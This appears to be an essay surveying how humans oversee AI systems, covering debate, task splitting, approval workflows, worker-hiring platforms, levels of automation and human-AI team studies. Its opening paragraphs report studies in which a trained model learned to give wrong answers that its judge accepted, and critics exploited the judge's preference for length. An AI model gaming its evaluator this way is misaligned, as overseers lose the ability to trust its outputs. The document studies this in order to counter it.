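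These results support debate over a single adviser, but not long chains of human verdicts, because even 75 percent is far below the 98 percent that already gave Hugh's tree a poor chance. It is also unclear why the judge should be human, since several of the AI judges answered about 85 percent of these questions correctly before seeing any debate, well above people's accuracy after debate. But debate didn't reliably improve the AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop was not statistically significant.

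An AI judge is much cheaper than a human one for training, where a model may need millions of verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker model. The stronger model soon learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for training on the correct answers.

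In preliminary runs, the critic learned to write long objections that won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with word limits of up to 150, but they think critics will probably exploit the judge by default. A human judge would have different weaknesses, and this experiment can't show whether a critic would find them.

### Problems that resist splitting

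All of these methods assume that someone can divide a question into parts that are easier to judge. Ought's film reviews show how this can fail even on one page of text. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and quotations calling the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats" seemed to support it. The reviewer meant immature adults. Someone who read the whole review would probably have seen this, but the evidence was scattered and no short quotation settled the matter.

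*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds the same problem in AI safety research. A person might split the question of whether a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals into questions about separate experiments, but someone still has to decide how relevant each experiment is, and experts may disagree. Splitting helps as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and researchers don't yet know how often that is true in this field.

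Christiano and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that amplification doesn't need an efficient split, only one that helps a little. If ten copies of a model working together do 10 percent better than one copy alone, their answers can still train a better model, and the process can repeat. The trained model may also learn to consider the question as a whole instead of working through the same parts. But this doesn't help with the film review, where reading the pieces separately points to the wrong answer.

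Critics also compare HCH to a bureaucracy. Large organisations often fail even when most of their employees mean well, and some critics think the main cause is that people are bad at dividing work cleanly. A manager explains a problem, the staff solve a slightly different one, and nobody notices because each department did its part. Hugh's copies could also solve the wrong problem if he asked which transit design was cheaper when he cared about fares.

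Defenders reply that HCH was never meant to be efficient. A real organisation has to pay its staff and finish on time, but an imaginary one can devote more than 99 percent of its effort to checking. Hugh could give the whole question to many teams before anyone split it, and have other teams criticise their work. His copies also want the same thing, so they wouldn't compete for promotion or hide bad news from him.

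That answers the complaint about waste and part of the complaint about error, but it helps less with missing knowledge. If Hugh can't tell a real transport engineer from a confident impostor, asking a thousand copies of him won't necessarily help, because they may not know what to check either. Defenders can choose a more capable person, or a team of specialists with good tools and data, but much of the result then depends on how well they choose. Cost also matters again once someone tries to build the system, because a developer who needs hundreds of human checks per answer will be competing with others who use fewer.

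### A person steering the model

Another group of proposals keeps one person at work throughout and connects them more closely to the model. AI safety researchers proposed cyborgism in 2023 as an alternative to handing research to AI agents. The language models they had in mind predicted text without pursuing goals and tended to lose track of long arguments. Companies saw this as a fault to fix, but the researchers wanted to leave it as it was and have a person direct the model, partly because they feared that more goal-directed models would be dangerous.

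The main example was Loom, a writing tool that shows several possible continuations of a text at once. The user chooses one, edits it or goes back to an earlier branch, and the model continues from there. Because the software waits for her choice at every step, she is a component of the system as well as its user. She has a chance to reject a bad assumption before the model builds on it, whereas a reviewer who sees only the finished report can miss it.

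This takes time. If she chooses among 12 continuations of 50 words each, reading them all at 240 words a minute takes two and a half minutes, so a draft of 5,000 words takes more than four hours. The total speedup is also limited. If a model can do half of a job and the person's half takes as long as before, the work can go at most twice as fast. If the model can do 90 percent, the limit is ten times.

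The evidence for cyborgism is mostly personal testimony. One heavy user of Loom described steering long stories without writing a word, but also said that GPT-3, which wrote them, had given little direct help with safety research. It is also unclear how much control the user keeps, since the model generates the 12 options she sees. AI companies have since put much more work into agents. Anthropic uses Claude to lead some of its research, which is the kind of delegation cyborgism was meant to avoid.

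### Connecting brains to models

If reading slows the person down, a faster connection to the AI might help. In *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, Beren Millidge (2023) argues that brain-computer interfaces, which read or stimulate brain activity, could eventually link people directly to AI systems. He presents the argument as speculative.

The brain's cortex and modern AI models are both large networks that learn mainly by finding patterns in their input. Millidge thinks they also represent information in similar ways, as combinations of simpler features that can often be added together. If so, a fairly simple mathematical conversion might translate between brain activity and a model's internal state. AI developers can already combine small add-ons that give an image model new styles or subjects. Millidge imagines people connecting to similar modules to gain a language, a sense or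 a skill, and expects working interfaces to be feasible within a few decades.

In his view the "key and only fundamental bottleneck" is the bandwidth for reading from and writing to the brain. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, give a reason to doubt that in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in roughly a billion. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information. Zheng and Meister get similar figures for activities such as solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded and playing fast video games.

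If people also think at about that rate, the brain would still limit a faster connection to the same speed. Zheng and Meister suggest that a telephone would do nearly as well as a bundle of electrodes. A speech implant described by Francis Willett and colleagues in 2023 falls within the estimate, having turned a paralysed woman's attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second by the same calculation. This was a great gain for someone who could no longer speak intelligibly, but it was no faster than an ordinary typist.

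Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. Someone carrying a full cup across a room constantly adjusts her balance and grip, even though her decision to cross the room takes only a few bits to describe. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) estimated a higher rate for speech as well, about 39 bits per second across 17 languages.

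The figure of 39 is still far below what Millidge's interface would need for exchanging whole experiences. The argument about movement is more serious, because the brain handles much information that never appears in deliberate choices. An interface might be able to read some of it. One could also reply that people perceive or imagine far more than they can express in a second. Zheng and Meister answer that much of this apparent richness is an illusion, since people often miss large changes in a scene they believe they are seeing in full.

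The 10-bit estimate therefore makes bandwidth unlikely to be the only fundamental bottleneck, though it doesn't prove that a better interface would be useless. Knowing how to design a bridge involves lasting changes to many connections in the brain. Even if brains and models represent bridges in similar ways, that similarity wouldn't by itself show how to write those changes safely. In a simpler job like the expense reviewer's, choosing between "approve" and "reject" takes one bit, which she could send in a tenth of a second at Zheng and Meister's rate, but she may still need several minutes to read the receipt and decide whether the dinner was really for a client.

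## How software sends work to a person and uses the answer

Suppose an employee claims €240 for a hotel night when the limit is €180. The agent reads the claim at ten on Tuesday morning, and the company's rules require a person to decide. The expense reviewer may answer with a single word, but the software goes through six steps to request that answer and act on it.

1. **Pause and save.** The agent stops work on the claim. The orchestrator writes everything needed to continue to a database, including the receipt, the version of the policy and the step the agent had reached. Otherwise a server restart overnight could wipe it out.
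2. **Assemble the context.** The software gathers what the reviewer needs: the receipt, the limit, the employee's note about a rail strike and the agent's proposed decision.
3. **Pick a person.** It looks for someone who has authority over hotel claims, is at work this week and didn't file the claim herself.
4. **Send the question.** The reviewer may approve, reject or ask the employee for more information, and has until noon on Thursday.
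5. **Validate the reply.** The software checks that the answer came from the right person, refers to this claim and is one of the three allowed. "Fine, but only €200" is none of them, so the software should send it back instead of guessing.
6. **Resume or take the safe default.** The agent acts on the answer. If none has come by Thursday noon, the claim stays unpaid and goes to a deputy.

Holding the money is safe for a hotel claim, but not when an employee is stranded abroad and needs a new ticket, so each kind of request needs its own default. The software also has to close a request once the default takes effect. If the deputy rejects the claim on Thursday afternoon and the reviewer's approval arrives on Friday, the late approval shouldn't trigger a payment.

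### When the facts change during the wait

The saved state describes the claim as it was at ten on Tuesday. By the time the reviewer approves the claim on Wednesday, the hotel may have refunded the night, or a colleague may have paid the bill with a company card. Her approval was right for the claim she saw, but an agent that resumes from the saved state will pay for the room again.

To prevent this, the software can read the live record just before paying and compare it with the version the reviewer saw. If nothing relevant has changed, or the only change is a corrected spelling of the hotel's name, it makes the payment. If the amount has changed, it shows her the difference and asks her again.

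Suppose something relevant to a claim changes once every 100 hours on average, at random. The chance of a change during a wait of *t* hours is

1 − e^(−*t*/100)

or about 4 percent for four hours and 38 percent for two days. With 40 claims a week and a four-hour wait, the agent would act on outdated facts once or twice a week. A check one second before payment cuts the chance to about three in a million. The database can close even that gap by making the payment conditional, so that it goes through only if the claim is still at the version the software has just checked.

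Checking works badly when the facts change faster than people answer. If a reviewer has to approve a flight whose price changes every ten minutes, the software may keep asking her to approve a new price. It is better to ask for an answer that stays valid when the price changes, such as permission to buy any fare under €300 before Friday.

Software agents can also make each other's work out of date. *Designing The Internet of Agents* (Scibelli, Gonzalez Papaux et al., 2025) describes a travel system in which one agent books a hotel, a second cancels it for a cheaper one, and a third schedules meetings around the first booking. A person usually takes longer to reply than an agent, so there is more time for things to change before the answer arrives.

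### Workflow standards and function calls

Business software handled most of these steps long before language models. BPEL, a language for describing business processes as sequences of calls to web services, had no step for a person to perform. In 2007 a group of companies including IBM, SAP and Oracle published BPEL4People, which added such a step, and WS-HumanTask, which defined the task itself.

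A task in WS-HumanTask is ready, then reserved when someone takes it, then in progress, and finally completed or failed. The specification distinguishes the people who may take a task from the person who has taken it, and lets designers exclude people, such as an employee who would otherwise approve her own claim. Tasks can have separate deadlines for starting and finishing, and missing one can trigger a notice or move the task to someone else. The standards body OASIS approved version 1.1 of both specifications in 2010, at a level below a full standard, and development has since stopped. BPMN, a notation that many workflow products now use, has a similar "user task".

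These standards were written for employees with known roles, but Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave programmers access to a crowd of strangers. In *TurKit*, Little, Chilton and colleagues let a program call these workers like any other function. In one example, a program asks workers for five things to see in New York, showing each worker the ideas so far, then has workers vote between pairs of ideas to sort the list.

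Such a program might run for days, and a crash could lose answers that the programmer had already paid for. TurKit deliberately crashes the program when an answer isn't ready, then later reruns it from the first line. The "once" command saves the result of each paid step in a database, so the rerun can reuse old answers and quickly reach the first unanswered question. The largest of 20 programs, with 956 tasks, took 10.6 seconds to rerun, which is short compared with the four minutes that even a one-cent task took, on average, to get its first answer.

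Every rerun has to follow the same path, so the program must store its random choices as well. TurKit stops with a warning if the program no longer matches the stored record. But that check wouldn't catch a change in the world. If a worker reported that a restaurant was open, TurKit would keep replaying that answer after the restaurant closed.

Barowy, Curtsinger and colleagues (2012), in *AutoMan*, automated more of the job. The programmer writes the question and the allowed answers, then sets a budget and a confidence level. The software handles deadlines, pay and the number of workers. Whenever nobody completes a task in time, the software raises the pay and the time allowed by the same factor, according to *Automan*, a later account of the system.

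Workers who noticed this might hold out for more money. To remove this incentive, AutoMan must multiply the pay by no more than 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that the task is still available in the next round. If a ten-cent task has an 80 percent chance of remaining, AutoMan can raise the pay to at most 12.5 cents. At that rate, a worker who waits can expect 0.8 × 12.5 = 10 cents, the same as she would get now. If the budget runs out, the program stops, and the programmer can add money or accept a less certain answer.

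### Asking several people

AutoMan asks several workers the same question because any one of them may be guessing. If *n* people choose at random among *k* answers, the chance that they all agree is

*k* × (1/*k*)ⁿ

People who guess at random can still all give the same answer. To get the chance of that below 5 percent, a question with two possible answers needs six people who agree, one with three needs four, and one whose answer is a seven-digit number needs two. *Automan* calls majority voting "neither necessary nor sufficient" for ruling out chance. It isn't sufficient because three people who answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins will always produce a majority.

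An answer can be wrong even when it isn't a guess, because careful people also make mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each judge a claim correctly 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time.

TurKit uses fewer votes by asking three people first, then adding one at a time until an answer has three votes. With these reviewers and two possible answers, the result would be right 94.2 percent of the time, the same as with a fixed vote of five, but would take only about 3.6 votes on average.

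The gain shrinks when the same claims mislead everyone. In each row below, one reviewer is right 80 percent of the time overall.

| Type of claims | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|
| All equally hard | 89.6% |
| One in five is misleading: each reviewer is right 40% of the time on those and 90% on the rest | 84.8% |
| One in four is very misleading: each reviewer is right 20% of the time on those and always on the rest | 77.6% |

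In the last row, three reviewers do worse than one. Designers can also create shared errors by accident. When Little and colleagues had workers decipher blurred text, each worker saw earlier guesses, and a few poor early ones could mislead later workers. Expense reviewers who all read the same agent's summary could have the same problem.

Separate voters can help when people build on each other's work. In another TurKit experiment, workers took turns improving a description of a lightning photograph, and five others voted on each change. One worker replaced some detail with praise for the picture, and only one of the five voters preferred that version.

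### Approval steps in current agent software

Agent frameworks have brought back the idea of stopping and rerunning a program. In LangGraph, an open-source framework whose version 1.0 came out in October 2025, a developer can place an interrupt anywhere in an agent's work. The framework saves the state, passes the question to the surrounding application and waits. When the answer arrives, LangGraph runs the interrupted step again from its beginning. If that step sent the employee an email before the interrupt, she will get it twice unless the developer guards against this. Programmers using TurKit had to take much the same precaution.

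LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, provides a ready-made approval step in which a person can approve, edit or reject an action. But a LangGraph interrupt waits indefinitely for an answer by default. The developer has to add a deadline, a safe default and a check that the facts still hold, and an application can seem to work well for months without them.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for AI applications to connect to outside tools and data. Since June 2025 it has included "elicitation", which lets a tool request information from the user in the middle of a job. An expense database, for example, could send a message and a short form with fields for text, numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a list. The user can submit the form, decline, or close it without choosing, and the application reports that action to the tool. A version published in November 2025 added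 a way to send the user to a web page to enter passwords and payment details, so that they don't pass through the AI application.

An elicitation question goes to whoever is using the application. If that is the employee who filed the hotel claim, the company would need other software to find a reviewer with the authority to answer. WS-HumanTask covered that step in more detail in 2007.

Scibelli and colleagues, some of whom work at Cisco's research group Outshift, propose design rules that fill some of these gaps. They recommend permission gates, safe defaults, ways to escalate a problem, and undo buttons, though an undo button is less useful after a bank transfer than after a bad edit to a document. Their software also limits an agent to filling in forms that developers have defined, so the agent can't create its own misleading approval screen.

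### Moving oversight out of the agent

If every agent in a company has its own approval code, the agents can end up with different limits and records. Cheng and Cheng propose a separate service to handle approvals for all of them. They compare it to earlier changes in business software, when developers moved data into databases in the 1970s and later moved workflows and staff roles into their own systems.

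The service determines when to involve a person, whom to involve, what kind of response is needed, and where to send the request. For example, it might text a manager about a payment but leave a routine audit on a dashboard.

An agent uses two main interfaces. It submits its request through the first, along with a "rubric" of criteria for approval. The service can decide the case itself or find a person to decide it. The agent periodically checks the second interface for the decision, which also shows whether a person or an automated process made it. Alternatively, the agent can supply a return address where the service will deliver the result. This avoids repeated queries but doesn't work for an agent on a private network that the service can't reach.

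With one service for all agents, the finance director only has to change an approval limit once. The company can also see from one set of records which actions people keep approving and which they often overrule.

The separation is only partial, because the agent still has to call the service and can supply both the facts and the criteria. If the agent misreads a receipt as €140, the service may approve the claim without asking anyone. A company could reduce this risk by having the service fetch the receipt itself, which the design allows, and by making its payment system refuse any transfer the service hasn't approved. The division of labour is sensible, but Cheng and Cheng report no trial of their system, and they don't describe a deadline or a check before resuming.

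### Booking people through an interface

In February 2026, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website that lets software call a person like a function to do tasks in the physical world. Liteplo's profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page calls this "turning humans into API's endpoints". An API is an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and an endpoint is an address that accepts them.

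*At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how an agent hires someone through the site. The agent connects through MCP or the site's API and searches for people by location and hourly rate. It can message someone directly or advertise a job. The site holds the payment while the person works and uploads proof, often a photograph with a time or location attached. The agent then checks the proof and releases the money. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an agent helping to run a convention that noticed beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

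The journalist Reece Rogers had less luck, reporting in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) that he "didn't make a single cent". According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, at first no agent contacted him, even at $5 an hour. One then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, and sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He also took a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each, but his contact changed the meeting point while he was in a taxi, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived.

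Two days in the launch month is a small sample, but larger counts also suggest that work was scarce. Becher reported about 590,000 workers and 11,300 open jobs, and Tani reported roughly 5,500 completed jobs. The number of separate open jobs was probably much lower. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 public listings on 20 February, offering 12,049 places in total. A single request for people to follow a social media account could have 500 places.

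Only 99 of the 303 listings came through the API or MCP, and a person could have been behind some of those. The site labelled nearly all the listings as human, including these 99, so workers couldn't tell who or what was hiring them. Of 37 listings marked completed, 35 showed no places filled. As a test, one of the researchers applied for a job, followed an Instagram page as required, and sent a screenshot. Nobody accepted the application or paid.

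By the end of May, people still seemed to be doing most of the hiring. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks, nearly all from RentAHuman. The sites labelled 676 as posted by people and 72 as posted by agents or bots, though nobody had verified those labels. Of the 779 tasks, 404 had already been cancelled. RentAHuman's home page lists more than 787,000 profiles and also invites human customers to post jobs.

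### What a uniform interface leaves out

RentAHuman shows that software can search for and book people in a standard way. There is much weaker evidence that the software can rely on the people it books, or that they can rely on it. Most of Rogers's trouble came from the hiring side, where nobody answered or had the flyers ready. Unlike an ordinary function, which needs only a valid input from the program that calls it, a person needs someone to answer questions, keep appointments and pay.

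The jobs also varied more than the interface did. About 31 percent of the tasks in YeckehZaare's sample required proof of identity, and 37 percent required a photograph. Among the 438 most demanding listings, he found 154 combinations of requirements, and a worker could not have guessed any of them from the price. In ChatTJB, an art project described by Fortune (2026), people answer users through what looks like a chatbot. Users may wait hours for an answer, which may be one person's opinion.

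People also remember earlier tasks. AutoMan's calculation assumes independent answers, so when the software reposts a task at higher pay, it has to stop workers who already answered the question from answering it again. Memory mostly helps the expense reviewer. After seeing four inflated bills from the same hotel, she may reject a fifth that looks fine by itself. A system that sends each claim to whoever is free would lose that knowledge unless it kept notes or sent similar claims to the same person. She also gets tired, so her tenth answer in an hour may be worse than her first.

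The person can also refuse, and a good interface treats refusal as a valid answer. MCP does this with its "decline" response, but a form with only "approve" and "reject" has no option for refusing the task itself. People can refuse for good reasons only if they know what the work is for. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) warns that an agent could track a person's movements by giving several workers small errands, each harmless by itself. Ought deliberately gave its participants pieces of a problem without showing them the whole. Using the same method on hired strangers can take away their chance to object.

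Sending work to a person raises legal questions that calling a software function doesn't. JURIST's commentary points out that an AI agent isn't a legal person, so it may be unclear who owes the worker money or who is responsible if the task is criminal. Precise instructions and fixed answers make a person easier for software to call, but the commentary argues that the more exactly software specifies the work, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company controlled their work so tightly.

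## Dividing roles between people and machines

The expense company's software can send the reviewer almost any question, so someone has to choose which ones she should get. This choice is a matter of role allocation, which means deciding which functions go to people and which go to machines. Engineers have argued about how to do this since the early 1950s, and the oldest method is to list what people and machines each do well.

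### Lists of strengths

In 1951 a group of American psychologists led by Paul Fitts, working on air traffic control, listed what people and machines each do better. They thought people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for long periods, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly, calculating, and doing many things at once. Readers usually took the list to mean that each function should go to whichever side does it better.

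Several entries have since moved from the human list to the machine list. A database can now store more than any clerk can remember, and the expense agent can recognise a hotel bill in a crooked photograph. But the method is still popular. *AI & Humans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) advises managers to give experienced people the roles that need context and judgment, and AI the tasks that need speed or can run in parallel. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) credits AI with speed, scale, consistency and information retrieval, and people with contextual knowledge, handling difficult cases and accountability.

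Accountability differs from the other functions the list assigns to people, because it isn't a skill at which a better model could overtake them. Machines could overtake people at the other functions, as they did at memory, so a company that allocates roles from a list has to keep revising it. The list also assigns each function entirely to people or to machines, while the reviewer and the agent share most of the work on a doubtful claim.

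### Levels and stages of automation

Thomas Sheridan, who had worked on the delayed mechanical hands, and William Verplank proposed a scale in 1978 for undersea robots that people control from the surface. It has ten levels, which engineers usually quote in a shortened form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
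| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The scale is still in use. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels of its own and maps each to a range on the older scale. The expense agent that waits for the reviewer's approval is at level 5 of the older scale, and the version with the noon list is at level 6.

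A single number can't describe an agent that reads every receipt by itself but may not pay every claim. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore proposed setting a separate level for each of four functions. For the expense agent, the settings might look like this:

| Function | Ordinary claim under €200 | €240 hotel bill, limit €180 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: the agent reads the receipt and the policy | High: the agent also finds the note about a rail strike |
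| Analysing it | High: the agent compares the price with the limit | High: the agent calculates the €60 excess |
| Deciding | High: the agent approves the claim | Medium: the agent proposes, the reviewer decides |
| Acting | High: the agent pays | Medium: the agent pays once she approves |

The company can now change one setting and leave the rest alone. For instance, if the agent often misreads receipts, employees could type in the amounts themselves while payment stays automatic.

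Parasuraman and colleagues would choose a level of automation by first asking how it affects the person's workload, awareness of the situation, skills, and temptation to stop checking. They would then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. They accepted high automation for gathering and analysing information if it was reliable, but advised more caution about decisions where a mistake could be dangerous. By this standard, the agent can safely decide about a €40 taxi fare, since the company can deduct a mistaken payment from the next one.

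The four functions affect one another more than the table shows. A misread receipt can keep a claim from reaching the reviewer at all. When a claim reaches her, the agent has already selected the facts she sees, so she may have less say in the decision than "medium" implies.

### How automation changes the remaining work

Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that automation creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. They rejected the assumption that automating a function simply removes it from the person's job, which is easy to make when using either lists or levels.

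Suppose that before the agent arrived, the reviewer spent two minutes on each of 360 ordinary claims and 12 minutes on each of 40 doubtful ones, for a total of 20 hours a week. The agent now handles the ordinary claims, which made up 90 percent of the claims but only 12 of the hours. If she also checks one in ten of its payments at five minutes each, that adds three hours, so her week takes 11 hours instead of the two that a 90 percent cut would suggest. She also sees few ordinary claims and may forget what a normal hotel bill looks like. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in industrial plants, where operators who rarely ran a process by hand lost the skills they would need when the automation failed.

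In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) find the same mistake in law. Policymakers notice something that algorithms do badly, add a person who is supposed to do it well, and ignore how the two will affect each other. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", from the old phrase "men are better at, machines are better at".

One example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with another vessel in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and allowed helmsmen to transfer steering between stations without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed the wrong one had control. The crew ended up with less control in manual mode, although a scale of automation would rate it as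 giving humans more.

### Designing for interdependence

In 2004 Gary Klein and colleagues asked what a machine would need to be a "team player", and based their answer on how people work together. Team members agree to pursue a shared goal and to warn each other if they can no longer do so. They can predict and direct one another. They also maintain common ground, the shared knowledge that lets them understand each other, and repair it when it breaks down. A reviewer going on holiday will normally tell her deputy which claims are urgent, but an agent passes on such information only if someone has designed it to.

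Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues described in 2014, turns these requirements into a method. For each step in a task, the designer asks who could perform it, who could help, and whether that help is necessary or merely useful. The designer then works out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other. For the expense system, the result might include the following:

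| | The reviewer must be able to | The agent must be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | See the receipt itself and the rule the agent applied | Detect that she is away or has 30 claims waiting |
| Predict | Know which claims it will pay without asking | Estimate when she will answer |
| Direct | Stop all payments to a suspicious hotel | Ask her for a missing fact |

This can lead to a different design from Fitts's list. If the agent reads faded receipts correctly 90 percent of the time and the reviewer 80 percent, a designer following the list would give the job to the agent. A designer using coactive design would also consider the employee, who remembers the price and could confirm it in a few seconds.

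Johnson's team used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and finished first among 26 teams. Each team remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The result is encouraging, but one win by a strong team can't show how much the method contributed. The method also takes more work than consulting a list, because every way of observing or directing the agent needs an interface, and someone has to find time to use it.

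### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) return to a scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, but define each of its five levels by what the user still has to do. They illustrate every level with the same agent and the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- **Operator:** The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms and summarises articles on request.
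- **Collaborator:** They share a plan. The user might keep the data analysis, give the reading to the agent, and take over any of its work at any time.
- **Consultant:** The agent leads and asks which literature to explore further. The user can request changes but may be unable to make them directly.
- **Approver:** The agent asks only when it needs something like a password or permission for an important step.
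- **Observer:** The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch.

The roles of consultant and approver are more alike than their names suggest. A consultant might tell the agent what the report should look like, while an approver confirms a format that the agent has already picked. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention and agree to everything.

They argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, because a developer can make even a very capable agent consult its user before every step. This seems right, but their proposed test doesn't quite fit that distinction. Evaluators would first run the agent without help, then gradually add human involvement until it passed. An agent built to consult its user constantly could pass the first round and receive the highest autonomy rating. The test therefore measures how much help an agent needs,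 which is closer to capability than to the role its developer chose for the user.

Companies have begun to adopt the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) applies it to agents that organisations build for their own use, and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels. Anyone who adopts the scale should define its terms, because their meanings vary. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents it alongside an earlier scale in which the consultant is the AI rather than the user. Feng and colleagues also define the user as whoever made the original request, so the expense reviewer does an approver's work without being a user.

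### Nine roles in law

Laws that require a person in the loop rarely specify what that person is for. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible roles, and one person may have several at once. The expense examples here are not theirs.

| Role | Purpose | In the expense system |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias, or a rule that doesn't suit the case | Allow an extra hotel night after a strike |
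| Resilience | Limit the damage when the system fails | Stop the agent when it pays everyone twice |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Explain a refusal |
| Dignitary | Treat the people affected with respect | Listen to an employee whom the agent suspects of fraud |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Sign for the month's payments |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risk | Appear on a form as "human oversight" |
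| Friction | Slow the system down | Hold large payments overnight |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Keep a post that a union negotiated |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Turn an employee's story into a valid claim |

Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud shows the value and limits of having people correct a machine's errors. An audit found that 93 percent of the system's fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a human reviewed them.

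Each role needs different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions must understand them but may not need to overrule them. Someone may also be held responsible for a result without being able to understand or change it.

Roles can also conflict. Suppose the expense company discovers a run of fake invoices and asks the reviewer to hold every payment above €1,000 until the next morning. It also wants her to correct the agent's mistakes within an hour. At three in the afternoon she sees that the agent has wrongly refused €1,500 for a flight that an employee has to book today. She must release the money to fulfil her corrective role, but her friction role requires her to hold it. If the company also measured her average response time, each deliberate delay would look like poor work.

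The company could resolve this conflict by having software hold payments to unfamiliar bank accounts overnight and letting her correct refusals at once for employees it already pays. But it has to notice the conflict first, which is a good reason to state the intended roles openly, as Crootof and colleagues advise. They also warn that people may defend a job by claiming that it prevents errors. A more accurate model might be the better choice if the aim is accuracy, but it won't help if the real aim is to preserve the job.

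### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compares these three conditions using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

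| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Same, decision tasks only | −0.27 |
| Same, creation tasks only | +0.19 |
| Same, where people did better alone | +0.46 |
| Same, where AI did better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It did worse on decision tasks, where participants chose from fixed options. It did better on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, but that gain was based on only 34 results and wasn't statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

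A pair can do worse than its better member because someone has to choose between two answers. In over 95 percent of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, the person with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. If the person sides with the correct answer in a share *c* of the cases where only one of them is right, the pair's accuracy is

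*ah* + *c* × [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

Two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as examples, give very different values of *c*.

| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Together | 69% | 90% |
| *c*, by the formula | 60% | 86% |
| *c* needed to match the better member | 69% | 61% |

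With the hotel reviews, people would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. They were poor at spotting fake reviews and, probably for the same reason, the AI's mistakes. With the birds, they knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong. The errors may not have been independent, but the calculation shows how skilled a person must be for their second opinion to be useful.

Later findings are mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found it again in a newer and almost entirely different set of experiments, all with generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone.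 Removing outlying experiments reduced this loss to 0.20. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

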